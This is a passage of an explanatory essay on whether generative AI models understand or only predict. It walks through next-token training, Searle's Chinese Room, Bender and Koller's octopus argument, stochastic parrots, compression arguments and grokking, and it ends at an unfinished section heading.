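# Do generative models predict or understand? The evidence, and what it means for reliability and hidden capabilities

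## How generative models are trained, and what "understanding" can mean

A generative model is a neural network that learns from a large body of text, images or other data to produce more data of the same kind. Large language models, the networks behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produce text and computer code; other generative models produce pictures, video or sound. Developers train these systems on a narrow task, which for language models is guessing what comes next in a text. The models' abilities come from that task and the training that follows it, not from programmed rules of grammar or physics. Researchers have disagreed for years about whether the resulting models understand anything, partly because they disagree about what the models do and partly because they disagree about what "understand" means. In a 2022 survey of language-processing researchers, cited in the textbook *Agentic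 Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), about half agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

### Predicting the next token

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, each with its own number in a fixed vocabulary. The pieces need not mean anything. For example, one common scheme splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). The network uses the tokens so far, called the context, to compute the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. To generate text, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the context and runs the network again. In an example from *Large Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the context is "So long and thanks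 for", and the next token has a 0.44 probability of being "all" and 0.33 of being "the". After the program adds "all", the probability that "the" comes next is 0.77.

The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps, where the upright bar means "given":

P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The table below shows invented probabilities that a model might give to the text "The keys are missing", treating each word as one token. The last column is the negative natural logarithm of each probability, which is larger for tokens the model rated less likely.

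| Context | Next token | Probability | −log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start of text) | The | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| The | keys | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| The keys | are | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| The keys are | missing | 0.04 | 3.22 |

Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.00004, or one in 25,000. Averaging the last column gives 2.53, and this average is the cross-entropy loss, the quantity that training tries to lower:

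loss = −(1/n) × [log P(w₁) + log P(w₂ | w₁) + … + log P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)]

After each batch of text, the training algorithm slightly adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its calculations, to reduce the loss. If an adjustment raised the probability of "missing" from 0.04 to 0.08, the loss on this text would fall to 2.36. Developers repeat this over text collections that often contain trillions of tokens.

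The training loss depends only on the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If a model gives "2" a certain probability after "The square root of 4 is", its loss on that token is the same whether it memorized the sentence or worked out the root. Training favors true completions only to the extent that the training text is true. During training, the model always predicts the next token from the real text, even if its earlier guesses were wrong, but in use it has to continue from its own output, including any mistakes.

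Most image and video generators are diffusion models, which learn a different task. The training program adds random noise to a picture and has the network predict that noise from the noisy picture and, usually, a caption. The loss is the average squared difference between the predicted noise and the noise added. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at a time until an image remains. Video generators do the same with a sequence of frames. Some systems instead turn images into tokens and treat them much as text. Diffusion models raise the same question about understanding as text models do, because they are trained to remove noise from pictures and are never given a theory of light, objects or space.

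### From base model to assistant

Training on next-token prediction is called pretraining, and it produces a base model. A base model continues text, so it may respond to a question with an answer or with more questions, because lists of questions also occur on the web. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call a base model a "highly capable but hardly useful completion engine".

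Post-training turns the pretrained model into something people can use. Developers usually begin by training it on examples of instructions and good responses, with the same cross-entropy loss as before. They then tune it on preferences. People or another model compare pairs of answers, and the developers adjust the model to produce the kind that was preferred. In one common method, a separate network called the reward model learns to predict these preferences and then scores the language model's answers.

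For mathematics and programming, developers don't need to rely on opinions, because a program can check whether a solution is correct or whether code passes its tests. Training a model this way is reinforcement learning on checkable answers. In the version that van Duijn and colleagues describe, the model writes several attempts at the same problem, an automatic checker rewards or penalises each one, and the training algorithm makes the better attempts more likely relative to the worse ones. Unlike in pretraining, the model doesn't have to match a reference text token by token. It can write any working before the answer, and the reward depends on whether the answer passes the check.

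The phrase "it only predicts the next token" is still accurate about how an assistant in 2026 produces text, one token at a time from a list of probabilities, but it is misleading about what those probabilities mean. When a base model gives "are" a probability of 0.50, that number estimates how often text like the training text would continue that way. After reinforcement learning, a token's probability also reflects how much such tokens helped to earn reward, so the model is no longer forecasting the next word of any existing body of text.

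The description fits agents even less well. Van Duijn and colleagues define an agent as a language model plus a harness, which is ordinary code that repeatedly runs the model, executes its tool calls and adds the results to its context. If the agent runs a program that crashes, the next tokens depend partly on the error message. So the description fits a base model fairly well and a current assistant or agent badly. That leaves open whether pretraining by itself rules out understanding, as some researchers infer from the training task, or tends to produce it, as others reply.

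### Three meanings of "understanding"

Keyon Vafa, who studies the question at Harvard, said in the university's *Does AI understand?* (2025) that "there's definitely no consensus" on what it would mean for a model to understand. People mean at least three things by "understanding": succeeding across the tasks that a concept covers, having an internal model of the subject and using it, and grasping meaning through contact with the world.

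In *Machine understanding* (2026), Chen, Grimm and colleagues distinguish prediction from understanding using two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP uses a table of past measurements. EQUATION computes the distance from the law of gravity, d = ½gt², where g is the acceleration of a falling body and t is the time. On one test, LOOK-UP gets 83% right and EQUATION only 76%, because the formula ignores air resistance. Which program understands falling objects better?

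If understanding is an ability, it has to extend to new cases and to questions about what would happen if things were different. A single score tests only a few of these, so that score isn't enough reason to pick LOOK-UP. Asked about 2.5 seconds, a time missing from the table, EQUATION gives about 31 metres, while LOOK-UP has no answer. Anyone can test for understanding in this sense without examining the inside of the system, and it may be all that matters to someone who wants a working tool. But any test covers a limited number of cases. A program that does well on falling stones may understand falling objects in general, or only compact objects falling where the air hardly matters, and we can't tell which from its answers about stones.

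On the internal-model view, EQUATION understands more than LOOK-UP regardless of their scores, because it contains the relation between time and distance and LOOK-UP does not. The counterpart in a generative model is a world model, an internal representation of the states of some domain and how they change, which the model uses to produce its outputs. It matters that the model uses this representation. Chen and colleagues imagine a person whose brain encodes Newton's law of gravitation but who commonly misapplies it, and most people would hesitate to say that person understands it. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, includes this requirement in the definition of understanding: the internal model must track real regularities, have a stable link to the thing it models, and support reliable prediction.

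Researchers also disagree about how much of an internal model is enough for understanding. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) propose grades of understanding. At the lowest, a network has one internal feature that unites the many appearances of a single thing; higher up, it connects facts about things and tracks changes; at the top, it has found a compact principle that replaces many memorised facts. *Beyond World Models* (2025) sets a higher standard, arguing from case studies that even a world model falls short of human-level understanding. A finding about a model's internals can therefore be good evidence of understanding by one standard but fail to meet another.

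Requiring contact with the world is a different sort of demand, because it concerns a model's history. If an image classifier labels a picture "class 949", Chen and colleagues say the label is about strawberries because the training pictures in that class showed strawberries and the people who labelled them meant strawberries. A model trained only on text seems worse placed to connect its words to things, like someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. The philosopher Cheryl Chen told Harvard that genuine understanding requires being "embedded in the world in a way that ChatGPT is not". Other philosophers think text can pass on the connection, much as people today can refer to Napoleon without having met him.

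Agents complicate this, because an agent that deletes a file and then cannot open it gets feedback from the world on its use of the words "delete" and "file". Van Duijn and colleagues note that this feedback reaches the model mostly as more text, and that it changes the weights only if developers later train on records of what the agent did. Contact with the world therefore seems to be a matter of degree, and a 2026 agent has more of it than a text-only base model.

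Chen and colleagues treat the right history as a condition for understanding, in addition to an ability or an internal model. They list subjective experience as another possible condition, but there is no widely accepted way to measure it, so the evidence about prediction is little help in judging whether a model meets it.

Even in the toy case, a system can understand in one of these senses but not another. If LOOK-UP's table holds real measurements, it has excellent contact with falling objects, but it still can't handle 2.5 seconds. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about a system and disagree about whether it understands. A benchmark measures ability directly but gives only indirect evidence of an internal model. The answer also depends on what counts as the system, since a model with a calculator and a search engine may be able to do things the model alone cannot.

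### Performance, competence and looking inside

Whichever meaning of "understanding" we use, the evidence usually starts with a test, and a test can overstate or understate what a person or system understands. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, what a person or system does on one occasion under particular conditions. A child who understands other people's beliefs may still fail a test about them because the question was confusingly worded.

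Keller and Eisenmann recount a case that shows both errors. In a standard test, someone finds a closed bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the question is what that person believes is inside. GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT, passed tests of this kind. In 2023 Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn, and the model often gave the same answer as before. Its earlier success could have come from familiarity with a well-known test, but its failure did not prove that it had no grasp of beliefs. In 2025 Pi and colleagues traced many such errors to a failure to infer that the person can see into the bag, and found that stating this explicitly removed many of them.

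A test's format can also make a model seem less competent than it is. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026) put 236 questions written by linguists and literary scholars to language models, and post-trained models did substantially better than base models. Some of that gap may be real skill in analysing language, but some may arise because base models do not reliably answer questions at all. A fairer test of a base model is often to compare the probabilities it gives to a right and a wrong continuation.

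An average score can also make an ability look steadier than it is. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on chains of statements about what is in front of or behind what, and scored the questions in pairs. On chains of length 4, GPT-4.1 averaged 98.3% and got both questions right in 97.0% of pairs. At length 1,024, it averaged 73.1% but got both right in only 56.8% of pairs. However, a person who understands "in front of" would also make a mistake somewhere in a chain of a thousand statements, at least without taking notes, so the errors on long chains do not show that the model failed to understand the relation.

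Better tests rule out some explanations for a model's correct answers. A model might use a heuristic, which is a rule that works in familiar cases without representing why. For example, the correct verb after "The keys to the cabinet" is "are", but the heuristic "agree with the nearest noun" gives "is". A model that prefers "are" is not relying on that heuristic. It may be relying on another, so at some point it helps to examine the model's internal computations.

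Researchers use probes to look for information inside a model. A probe is a simple predictor trained to read some property of the input, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, from the model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes that input. If the probe succeeds on sentences it has not seen, the activations probably contain the information. But the model may not use it, and a powerful enough probe can learn the task by itself.

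A causal intervention tests whether a model uses a particular piece of information. Researchers change the activations while the model runs and check whether the output changes as they predicted. Millière and Buckner cite experiments in which erasing information about grammatical number made a model worse at matching verbs to subjects, which is strong evidence that the model had been relying on that information. The method requires access to a model's weights, so most of this work outside the large developers concerns small models and narrow tasks, and there is hardly any on agents.

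## The case that models predict without understanding

Most philosophers and linguists who deny that language models understand argue from what a computer does with symbols or from what the training data leaves out, rather than from test scores or measurements of activations. The oldest of the well-known arguments dates from 1980 and was about programs very different from today's neural networks, but if it is sound, it applies to both kinds of program.

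### Searle's Chinese Room

In the 1970s, Roger Schank's group at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned, and he storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate the hamburger, but such a program could answer that he didn't, because the programmers had stored a description of what usually happens in restaurants. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) argued against the claim that such a program literally understands the story, a position he called strong AI. He did not object to "weak AI", which treats programs as tools for studying the mind.

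Searle imagines being locked in a room with some Chinese writing and a rule book in English. He knows no Chinese and can tell the characters apart only by their shapes. People outside pass in more characters, and the rules tell him which ones to pass back. He doesn't know that the papers contain a description of restaurants, a story and some questions, or that the characters he passes back are the answers. Eventually the rules and his skill at following them become so good that his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's, even though he still doesn't understand any Chinese.

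The argument has four steps:

1. A program is a set of rules for handling symbols by their shape alone.
2. A person could follow any such rules and give good answers in Chinese without understanding Chinese.
3. A computer running the same program has nothing relevant that the person lacks.
4. So running a program, whatever the program is, can never be enough for understanding.

Searle uses "understanding" to mean knowing what words are about, as he does with English but not with Chinese. Philosophers call this intentionality. He accepts that understanding comes in degrees, and says he understands French better than German, but he says the computer's understanding is not "partial or incomplete; it is zero". He thinks some machines can understand, since he counts brains as machines. In his view, a brain understands because of its biological causal powers, whereas a program has "only a syntax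 but no semantics".

Searle's argument also applies to neural networks, because a language model computes its output by multiplying and adding numbers, which a person could do with pencil and paper. Searle considers a program that simulates every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. He replaces the neurons with water pipes, has a man open and close the valves according to an English rule book, and concludes that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese.

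The most common objection, which Searle calls the systems reply, is that the man is only part of a system that includes the rules and the papers, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise everything and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. The computer scientist John McCarthy rejected this answer in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980). He distinguishes the man from the process the man carries out in his head. Everyone agrees that the man doesn't understand Chinese, but that doesn't settle whether the process does, just as a fact about one program on a laptop need not be true of another.

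McCarthy's point seems right, and it means we cannot infer "nothing there understands" from "the man does not understand". But it gives no reason to think that the system does understand. McCarthy says only that Jekyll understands if "certain other conditions for understanding are met", and people disagree about those conditions. Searle objects that the systems reply begs the question, and that by the same standard his stomach would understand things, because it too can be described as processing information.

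The example also relies heavily on intuition. A model with 100 billion weights needs roughly 200 billion arithmetic operations per token, so a person doing one per second would spend more than 6,000 years on each token. That person would obviously learn no Chinese from the work, but it is much less obvious whether a process of that size understands Chinese.

Searle assumes from the start that the Chinese Room gives perfect answers, so how well a language model performs can't count for or against his argument. The argument therefore can't help anyone predict when a model will go wrong.

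### The octopus argument

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) make the riskier and more useful claim that a system trained only on the form of language "has a priori no way to learn meaning", and that its behaviour would eventually show that it hadn't learned meaning.

Form, in their definition, is anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. Meaning is a relation between forms and something outside language:

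M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions, I is the set of communicative intents (what speakers want to get across), and M contains each pair of an expression and an intent it can evoke. To understand an expression is to work out the intent behind it, and dictionary definitions are not enough for this. "Never ask two China trips to the same party" makes sense only to a listener who works out that a "China trip" is a person just back from China. Bender and Koller also recognise conventional meaning, the part of meaning that stays constant across uses. They hold that this too connects words to things outside language, because a sentence's truth depends on how the world is.

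The argument is that a model trained on next-token prediction is given expressions but not the intents behind them. Expressions alone do not contain enough information to work out which intents go with them, so the model cannot learn the relation between the two. Because understanding means having learned that relation, the model does not understand.

They illustrate this with two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and chat by telegraph through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Small talk goes well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for comments, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to say that to similarly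 worded messages. A may be satisfied, but only by reading a meaning into the reply. Then a bear attacks A, who asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. Bender and Koller expect the deception to fail here, because the octopus has nothing useful to send.

They put the bear question to GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and got the reply "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's assistants give sensible advice about bears, so that failure no longer supports the argument. But their better answers don't settle whether their training still fits the argument's premises.

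A narrower version replaces English with the programming language Java. Bender and Koller imagine a model trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub but never shown a compiler or any program's inputs and outputs. They argue that this model could not learn what a program means, which is the function from its inputs to its outputs. This version is easier to test because running a program shows what it means.

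One weakness of the octopus story is that the octopus has two handicaps. It can learn only from form, and it has very little form to learn from, just two people's conversations, which apparently never mention weapons. A language model's training text, by contrast, includes instructions for building catapults and advice on surviving bear attacks. The octopus might fail because the topic is new to it, in which case a person who had never heard of bears might do no better.

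A more general reply is that patterns in text partly reflect patterns in the world. The way ropes and coconuts behave leads people to write that wet ropes slip and that coconuts are hard. Bender and Koller accept something close to this when they write that whatever the octopus learned "is a reflection of A and B's communicative intents", but they deny that it is enough.

A table of road distances roughly illustrates the limits of this reply. Given the distances between enough towns, someone who has never visited the region can draw a fairly good map and use it to work out new facts, such as which towns lie between two others. But the distances alone don't show which way is north or whether the map is a mirror image, and they don't help anyone recognise a town on arrival. Similarly, text could give a model much of the world's structure without linking its words to particular things. That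 would be enough for much practical advice about catapults, but it would not let the octopus pick out a coconut from a row of objects, which is one of the things Bender and Koller say it couldn't do.

Training on images and on the results of actions supplies some of what the octopus lacks. Bender and Koller define a language model as a system trained only to predict strings, so their claim doesn't cover a model that also learns from captioned photographs or from whether its code passed a test. Even a text-only collection contains more than form in their sense. Real Java repositories, for example, include tests that specify what a function should return for a given input, which is part of the information the thought experiment withholds.

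Adding cameras and tools to a model may answer Bender and Koller's argument, but it does not answer Searle's. Searle considered a robot with a camera and moving limbs, and imagined himself inside it in place of its computer. He pointed out that the camera's signals would reach him as more meaningless symbols.

### Stochastic parrots

The phrase "stochastic parrots" brought this view to the public. It comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), which is mostly about other things, such as whether language models had become too big, their environmental impact, and biases in text from the web. "Stochastic" means involving chance, as in the choice of each token. The paper defines a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how they combine, "without any reference to meaning" (quoted in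 the blog post *Artificial nor intelligent*).

This argument extends the octopus argument with a claim about readers. According to the authors, a model's text isn't grounded in communicative intent, a model of the world or a model of the reader's state of mind. People still find it coherent because we make sense of language by asking what its author must have been trying to say, so the meaning we find in the text comes from us. There is good evidence for the claim about readers. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, recalls ELIZA, a 1966 chatbot that turned "You hate me" into "What makes you think I hate you?" by swapping pronouns and adding stock phrases. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, was shocked when his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Feeling understood is therefore poor evidence of understanding, but a system that produces the feeling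 may still understand, since people produce it too.

Salvaggio (2026) read the passage sentence by sentence and found that the three things the authors say are missing need separate treatment. He accepts that a model has no message of its own to send. He found it hardest to accept that a model of the reader is missing, because developers tune models on human ratings and so fit the text to an imagined reader. He thinks a language model refers to how people talk, which is different from the state of the world. But whether a network has a world model is a factual question that researchers can investigate by looking inside it. Showing that models have no intentions would not show that they have no world model.

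The paper's reason for its claim is that the training data "never included sharing thoughts with a listener". Salvaggio notes the easy rebuttal that much of the web consists of people doing exactly that. He still sides with the paper, arguing that the text keeps the form of these exchanges but loses the intent behind them.

Bender still holds the view. The 2026 article says that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are more complex than ELIZA but "at a fundamental level they are also only manipulating linguistic form". Some philosophers say it is a mistake to infer a lack of understanding from a description like this, and call the mistake the redescription fallacy. When companies report that a model can reason, Bender suggests instead that the system is modelling which words tend to follow which, and that the people testing it interpret the output as reasoning. Bender also rejects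 the reply that humans are no different, which Sam Altman of OpenAI made in 2022 when he tweeted "I am a stochastic parrot and so r u".

The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'* quotes a stronger remark from a November 2024 lecture: when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance". Taken literally, this is false. A system answering by chance would get about a quarter of four-option questions right, and models have done far better than that for years. A more defensible reading is that the model gave the correct answer for some reason other than its being true. That is a fair description of pretraining, but it fits much less well once developers reward a model for answers that pass a check.

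The stochastic parrot claim is also narrower than popular use suggests. Mitchell limits the metaphor to language models in a March 2026 post, *No, "AI" is not a Stochastic Parrot*. Bender's article likewise treats "AI" as a label for unrelated technologies, so the paper's metaphor never covered a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Agents are harder to classify, because a language model is only one part of an agent. In Cybernetic Forests' *On Flocks*, Salvaggio reports "stepping back from the stochastic parrot frame" for such systems.

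### Interpolation between familiar cases

People can doubt that models understand without holding any theory of meaning. They can argue that training fits a very flexible curve to the examples, and that the model answers a new question by interpolating, or estimating between similar known cases. On this view, models look competent because their training data covers so much that most questions are close to something in it. They should fail where the data is thin and they have to extrapolate, or estimate beyond the known cases.

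In the earlier example of falling objects, suppose LOOK-UP's table holds exact distances for every whole second up to 3. We improve the program so that it draws straight lines between the entries and extends the last line beyond them.

| Time (seconds) | Distance by the law of gravity (metres) | LOOK-UP's estimate (metres) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 30.7 | 31.9 | 4% too high |
| 4 | 78.5 | 68.7 | 12.5% too low |
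| 10 | 490.5 | 215.8 | 56% too low |

If we tested the program only on times between 2 and 3 seconds, we would conclude that it was nearly perfect. Much machine-learning evaluation has the same limit, because the test questions come from the same source as the training data. Researchers call success on such held-out data "generalization", but some also use the word for an ability to learn as flexibly as people do. Bender warns against confusing the two.

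However, the program fails at 10 seconds because it uses time as its input, while distance rises in a straight line with the square of the time. Given the squared times instead, the same program needs only two table entries to get the right answer at 10 seconds or any other time. So fitting a line to examples does not by itself make a learner fail far from them. The result depends on what the learner represents, so the claim that models merely interpolate is a claim about their internal representations, and someone has to check it.

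The word "between" is also a problem, because a paragraph has so many features that hardly any new paragraph lies strictly between old ones. Comparing word for word doesn't help, since nearly every long answer is new by that standard. The claim therefore needs a looser idea of similarity, and its defenders have to define it before they see the results. Otherwise they could call every success familiar and every failure unfamiliar, and no result could count against the claim.

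Unlike Searle's argument, this one yields predictions that can be stated before testing. Accuracy should depend on how common a type of problem is in the training data, even when the rule and the number of steps are the same. For example, finding the day of the week is no harder for a date in 2924 than for one in 2024, but people have written far more about 2024. Accuracy should also fall when a tester changes only the wording or an irrelevant detail. People do worse on unfamiliar problems too, so a drop alone is weak evidence that a model lacks understanding. Stronger evidence would be a model that solves one version of a problem but fails on another that anyone who understood the rule would recognize as the same.

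Early language models often behaved as predicted. Bender and Koller cite two 2019 studies of BERT, a Google model that scored well on tests of whether one statement supports or follows from another. In one study, its score on a test of arguments fell to chance after researchers added examples that negated part of the originals. The other study used sentence pairs designed to defeat rules based on shared words. For instance, "The judge thanked the lawyer" has nearly the same words as "The judge was thanked by the lawyer" but doesn't follow from it. BERT did significantly worse than chance on those pairs, as we would expect of a model that relied on shared words.

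BERT is small and old by current standards, so these studies are more useful for working out how to test the claim than for judging the models people use now. Bender calls for "severe" tests, which a system would probably fail if it lacked the ability in question. If the claim is right, researchers who look inside a model should also find either no representation of the underlying rule or situation, or one they can change without affecting the output.

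Behavioural tests become harder to interpret as training data grows. When a model starts to solve a kind of problem it used to fail, it may have learned the rule, or its developers may have added thousands of similar examples to its training data. Outside researchers usually can't see that data, so they often can't tell which happened.

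## The case that accurate prediction produces understanding, wholly or in part

Some of the people who built today's language models disagree with the sceptics about what the same training task teaches a network. They think a network can predict text passably by learning habits of wording, but can predict it very well only by learning about the things the text describes.

### The detective novel

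Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave the best-known version of this argument in a March 2023 conversation with Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. In the transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he describes a detective novel with a complicated plot, many characters and unclear clues. The detective names the culprit on the last page, and the task is to predict that name, which a reader who has lost the plot can only guess. Sutskever argues that as a network gets better at predicting such words, its understanding of the text "keeps on increasing". In *AI Opener* (2023), Nvidia's report on the same event, he sums up what the network learns as "some representation of the process that produced the text".

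Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, made a similar argument on *60 Minutes* in October 2023. He accepted that chatbots just predict the next word, but said that "to predict the next word you have to understand the sentences" (CBS News, *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks*, 2023). He applied the idea to people on the New Yorker Radio Hour, saying that choosing the next word while writing might look like auto-complete but involves "more or less everything you ever learned" (WNYC Studios, *Geoffrey Hinton*).

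The argument has four steps:

1. Some words depend on facts that the earlier text implies but does not state.
2. A predictor that works out those facts will do better on those words than one that ignores them.
3. Training keeps adjusting the network towards better predictions.
4. So a network that predicts well enough works out those facts.

Predicting text can be harder than writing it. A detective novelist chooses the culprit before writing the last page, but a model predicting that page has to infer the culprit from the clues. Someone who writes "8,633 = 89 × 97" may have started by multiplying the two primes, but a model that has read only "8,633 =" has to factorise the number. So learning to predict what people write need not limit a model to what people can do. In his interview with Patel, *Ilya Sutskever*, Sutskever challenged the claim that next-token prediction cannot surpass human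 performance.

He also had some early evidence. Before the first GPT model, OpenAI researchers trained a small network to predict the next character in unlabelled Amazon reviews, and found that one of its neurons tracked whether the review was favourable. The argument predicts this, because happy and angry customers go on to write different things. But mood is about the easiest hidden fact to infer from a review, since words like "love" and "broken" indicate it, and solving a murder is much harder.

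Sutskever argues that text alone can teach a model about the world, and he uses colour as an example. Networks trained only on text place red closer to orange than to blue, although they have never seen light. He thinks visual information "slowly leaks in through text", and that pictures teach some of the same things faster, along with others that text doesn't capture. The example supports his claim that a model can learn from text how colours relate to one another. It doesn't settle the octopus argument, because a model could know all those relations and still be unable to pick out a red object.

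Hinton's own evidence was GPT-4's answer to a riddle he had made up. The rooms in his house are white, blue or yellow, yellow paint fades to white within a year, and he wants every room to be white in two years. The answer was to repaint the blue rooms and leave the yellow ones. It also included a point Hinton hadn't thought of, that white paint on the yellow rooms might end up a slightly different shade. The answer is better evidence because the riddle was new rather than published, but a single success can't rule out that GPT-4 used a heuristic.

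### Prediction as compression

Sutskever's more formal reason for optimism is that training a model to predict text also trains it to compress text. He argues that a program which compresses data very well must "extract all the hidden secrets which exist in it".

The link between prediction and compression is a mathematical result that goes back to Claude Shannon in 1948. As Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, explain, anyone with a predictive model can use it to encode a text x₁, …, xₙ without losing anything, in almost exactly this many bits (zeros and ones):

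code length = −[log₂ p(x₁) + log₂ p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log₂ p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)]

A symbol takes one bit to encode if the model gave it a probability of one half, three bits if the probability was one eighth, and almost no bits if it was close to one.

The encoding method is arithmetic coding. The sender starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it into one piece for each possible symbol, with widths equal to the model's probabilities. The sender then keeps the piece for the symbol that actually comes next and repeats the process within it. Delétang and colleagues use the string "AIXI" as an example. The model gives A a probability of 0.45, so after one letter the interval runs from 0 to 0.45. It gives I a probability of 0.6 after A, so the interval shrinks to 0.09 to 0.36. After the last letter, the sender transmits a binary fraction that identifies the final interval, which takes seven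 bits here. The receiver runs the same model, divides the interval in the same way and reads off the letters. A well-predicted symbol hardly shrinks the interval, so it adds little to the length of the code.

The average code length per token is the cross-entropy loss from the first section, with a different base for the logarithm, as *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) also notes. Lowering the loss therefore shortens the code. The model that gave "The keys are missing" one chance in 25,000 could encode it in 14.6 bits.

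Knowing the rule behind some data can shorten its code a great deal. Consider the 60 digits that begin:

1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 3, 1, 4, 5, 9, 4, 3, 7, 0

Each digit after the first two is the last digit of the sum of the previous two, so 5 and 8 give 13, and the next digit is 3. A predictor that doesn't use this rule might give every digit a probability of 0.1. Encoding the sequence would then take 3.32 bits per digit, or 199 bits for all 60. Odd digits are twice as common as even ones, but using that fact reduces the total by only about five bits. With a predictor that uses the rule, encoding the first two digits still takes 6.6 bits. If it gives the right digit a probability of 0.99 each time after that, the other 58 take less than one bit together, and the whole sequence takes 7.5 bits.

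In theory, a good enough compressor would always exploit a rule like this. Delétang and colleagues describe the Solomonoff predictor, an ideal method that combines the predictions of every possible computer program and gives a program of L bits a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so shorter programs count for more. For any data, its code is at most L bits longer than the code from any given L-bit program. If a 100-bit program can express the digit rule, the Solomonoff predictor's code is at most 100 bits longer than that program's, whether the sequence has 60 digits or 60 million. With enough data, it would therefore predict as if it knew the rule.

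But no computer can run the Solomonoff predictor. Developers instead adjust the weights of one large network, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the network will learn the shortest program.

### Why a low loss leaves the method open

Suppose another predictor hasn't learned the digit rule but has memorised which digit follows each pair in the 60-digit sequence. It also gives that digit a probability of 0.99, and for any other pair it gives every digit 0.1. We then test both predictors on 12 digits that follow the same rule but start with 2 and 1, a pair that never occurs in the 60-digit sequence: 2, 1, 3, 4, 7, 1, 8, 9, 7, 6, 3, 9.

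| Predictor | Bits for the original 60 digits | Bits for the 12 new digits |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the rule | 7.5 | 6.8 |
| Memorised the pairs | 7.5 | 39.9 |

The two predictors give identical probabilities on the original sequence, so they have identical losses. We can distinguish them only by testing them on the new sequence or examining how they work inside. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined an extreme case, a machine now known as Blockhead that holds intelligent conversations by looking up every reply in a huge table. Language models do not literally work this way. Millière and Buckner cite studies showing that models produce text absent from their training data and can memorise only a limited amount.

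A defender of the compression argument can reply that we should count the size of the predictor as well as the code. The rule fits on one line, but the memorised table holds 58 digits, or about 193 bits even without counting the storage for the pairs, which is enough to cancel the whole saving.

Delétang and colleagues did this count for real models. Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion weights, compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9% of its original size, compared with 32.3% for the ordinary compression program gzip. Adding the weights, at two bytes each, raised the total to 1,408.9%, about 14 times the size of the original file. This count is harsh, since developers train such a model on far more than a gigabyte of text. Another accepted method adds the size of the training program instead of the weights, which favours large networks, but the researchers considered it impractical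 to run on theirs.

A model with 14 gigabytes of weights can't store trillions of tokens word for word, so it has to compress them. But it could do this with general rules in some places and rough approximations in others, and you couldn't tell from its average loss which it used where.

The detective novel has the same problem. If there are eight equally likely suspects, identifying the culprit takes three bits of information. A heuristic about the genre, such as "it's never the first person the police arrest", might supply two of those bits by narrowing the list to two suspects, without using any clues. Solving the case supplies the third, which is one bit out of 360,000 in a novel of 120,000 tokens at three bits per token. Keeping track of who knows what also helps to predict the characters' conversations, so following the plot improves prediction by more than this one bit. Still, training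 favours whatever helps to predict common words much more strongly. The argument is that a network must follow the plot to predict "well enough", but "well enough" is left undefined.

Researchers have watched a network change its method while its training score stayed perfect. Beckmann and Queloz recount a 2023 experiment in which Nanda and colleagues trained a small network on addition that wraps round at 113, as hours wrap round at 12, so that 55 + 71 = 13. The network soon got every training sum right but did badly on sums it hadn't seen, as it would if it had memorised the answers. After roughly 10,000 passes through the training sums, its accuracy on unseen sums rose sharply to nearly 100%. By then it had a compact mechanism that added numbers by combining rotations around a circle.

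This delayed switch is called grokking. In these experiments it happened only when the researchers also penalised large weights, which discourages the network from keeping many memorised answers. So to learn the rule, the network needed both pressure to get the training sums right and an inductive bias, a tendency to prefer some kinds of solution over others.

Unlike that small network, a large language model usually trains on most passages only once or a few times, so it can't keep its loss low just by memorising them. It has to predict new text well. But the new text is of the same general kind as the old, and a large enough collection of heuristics might also predict it well.

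### The redescription fallacy

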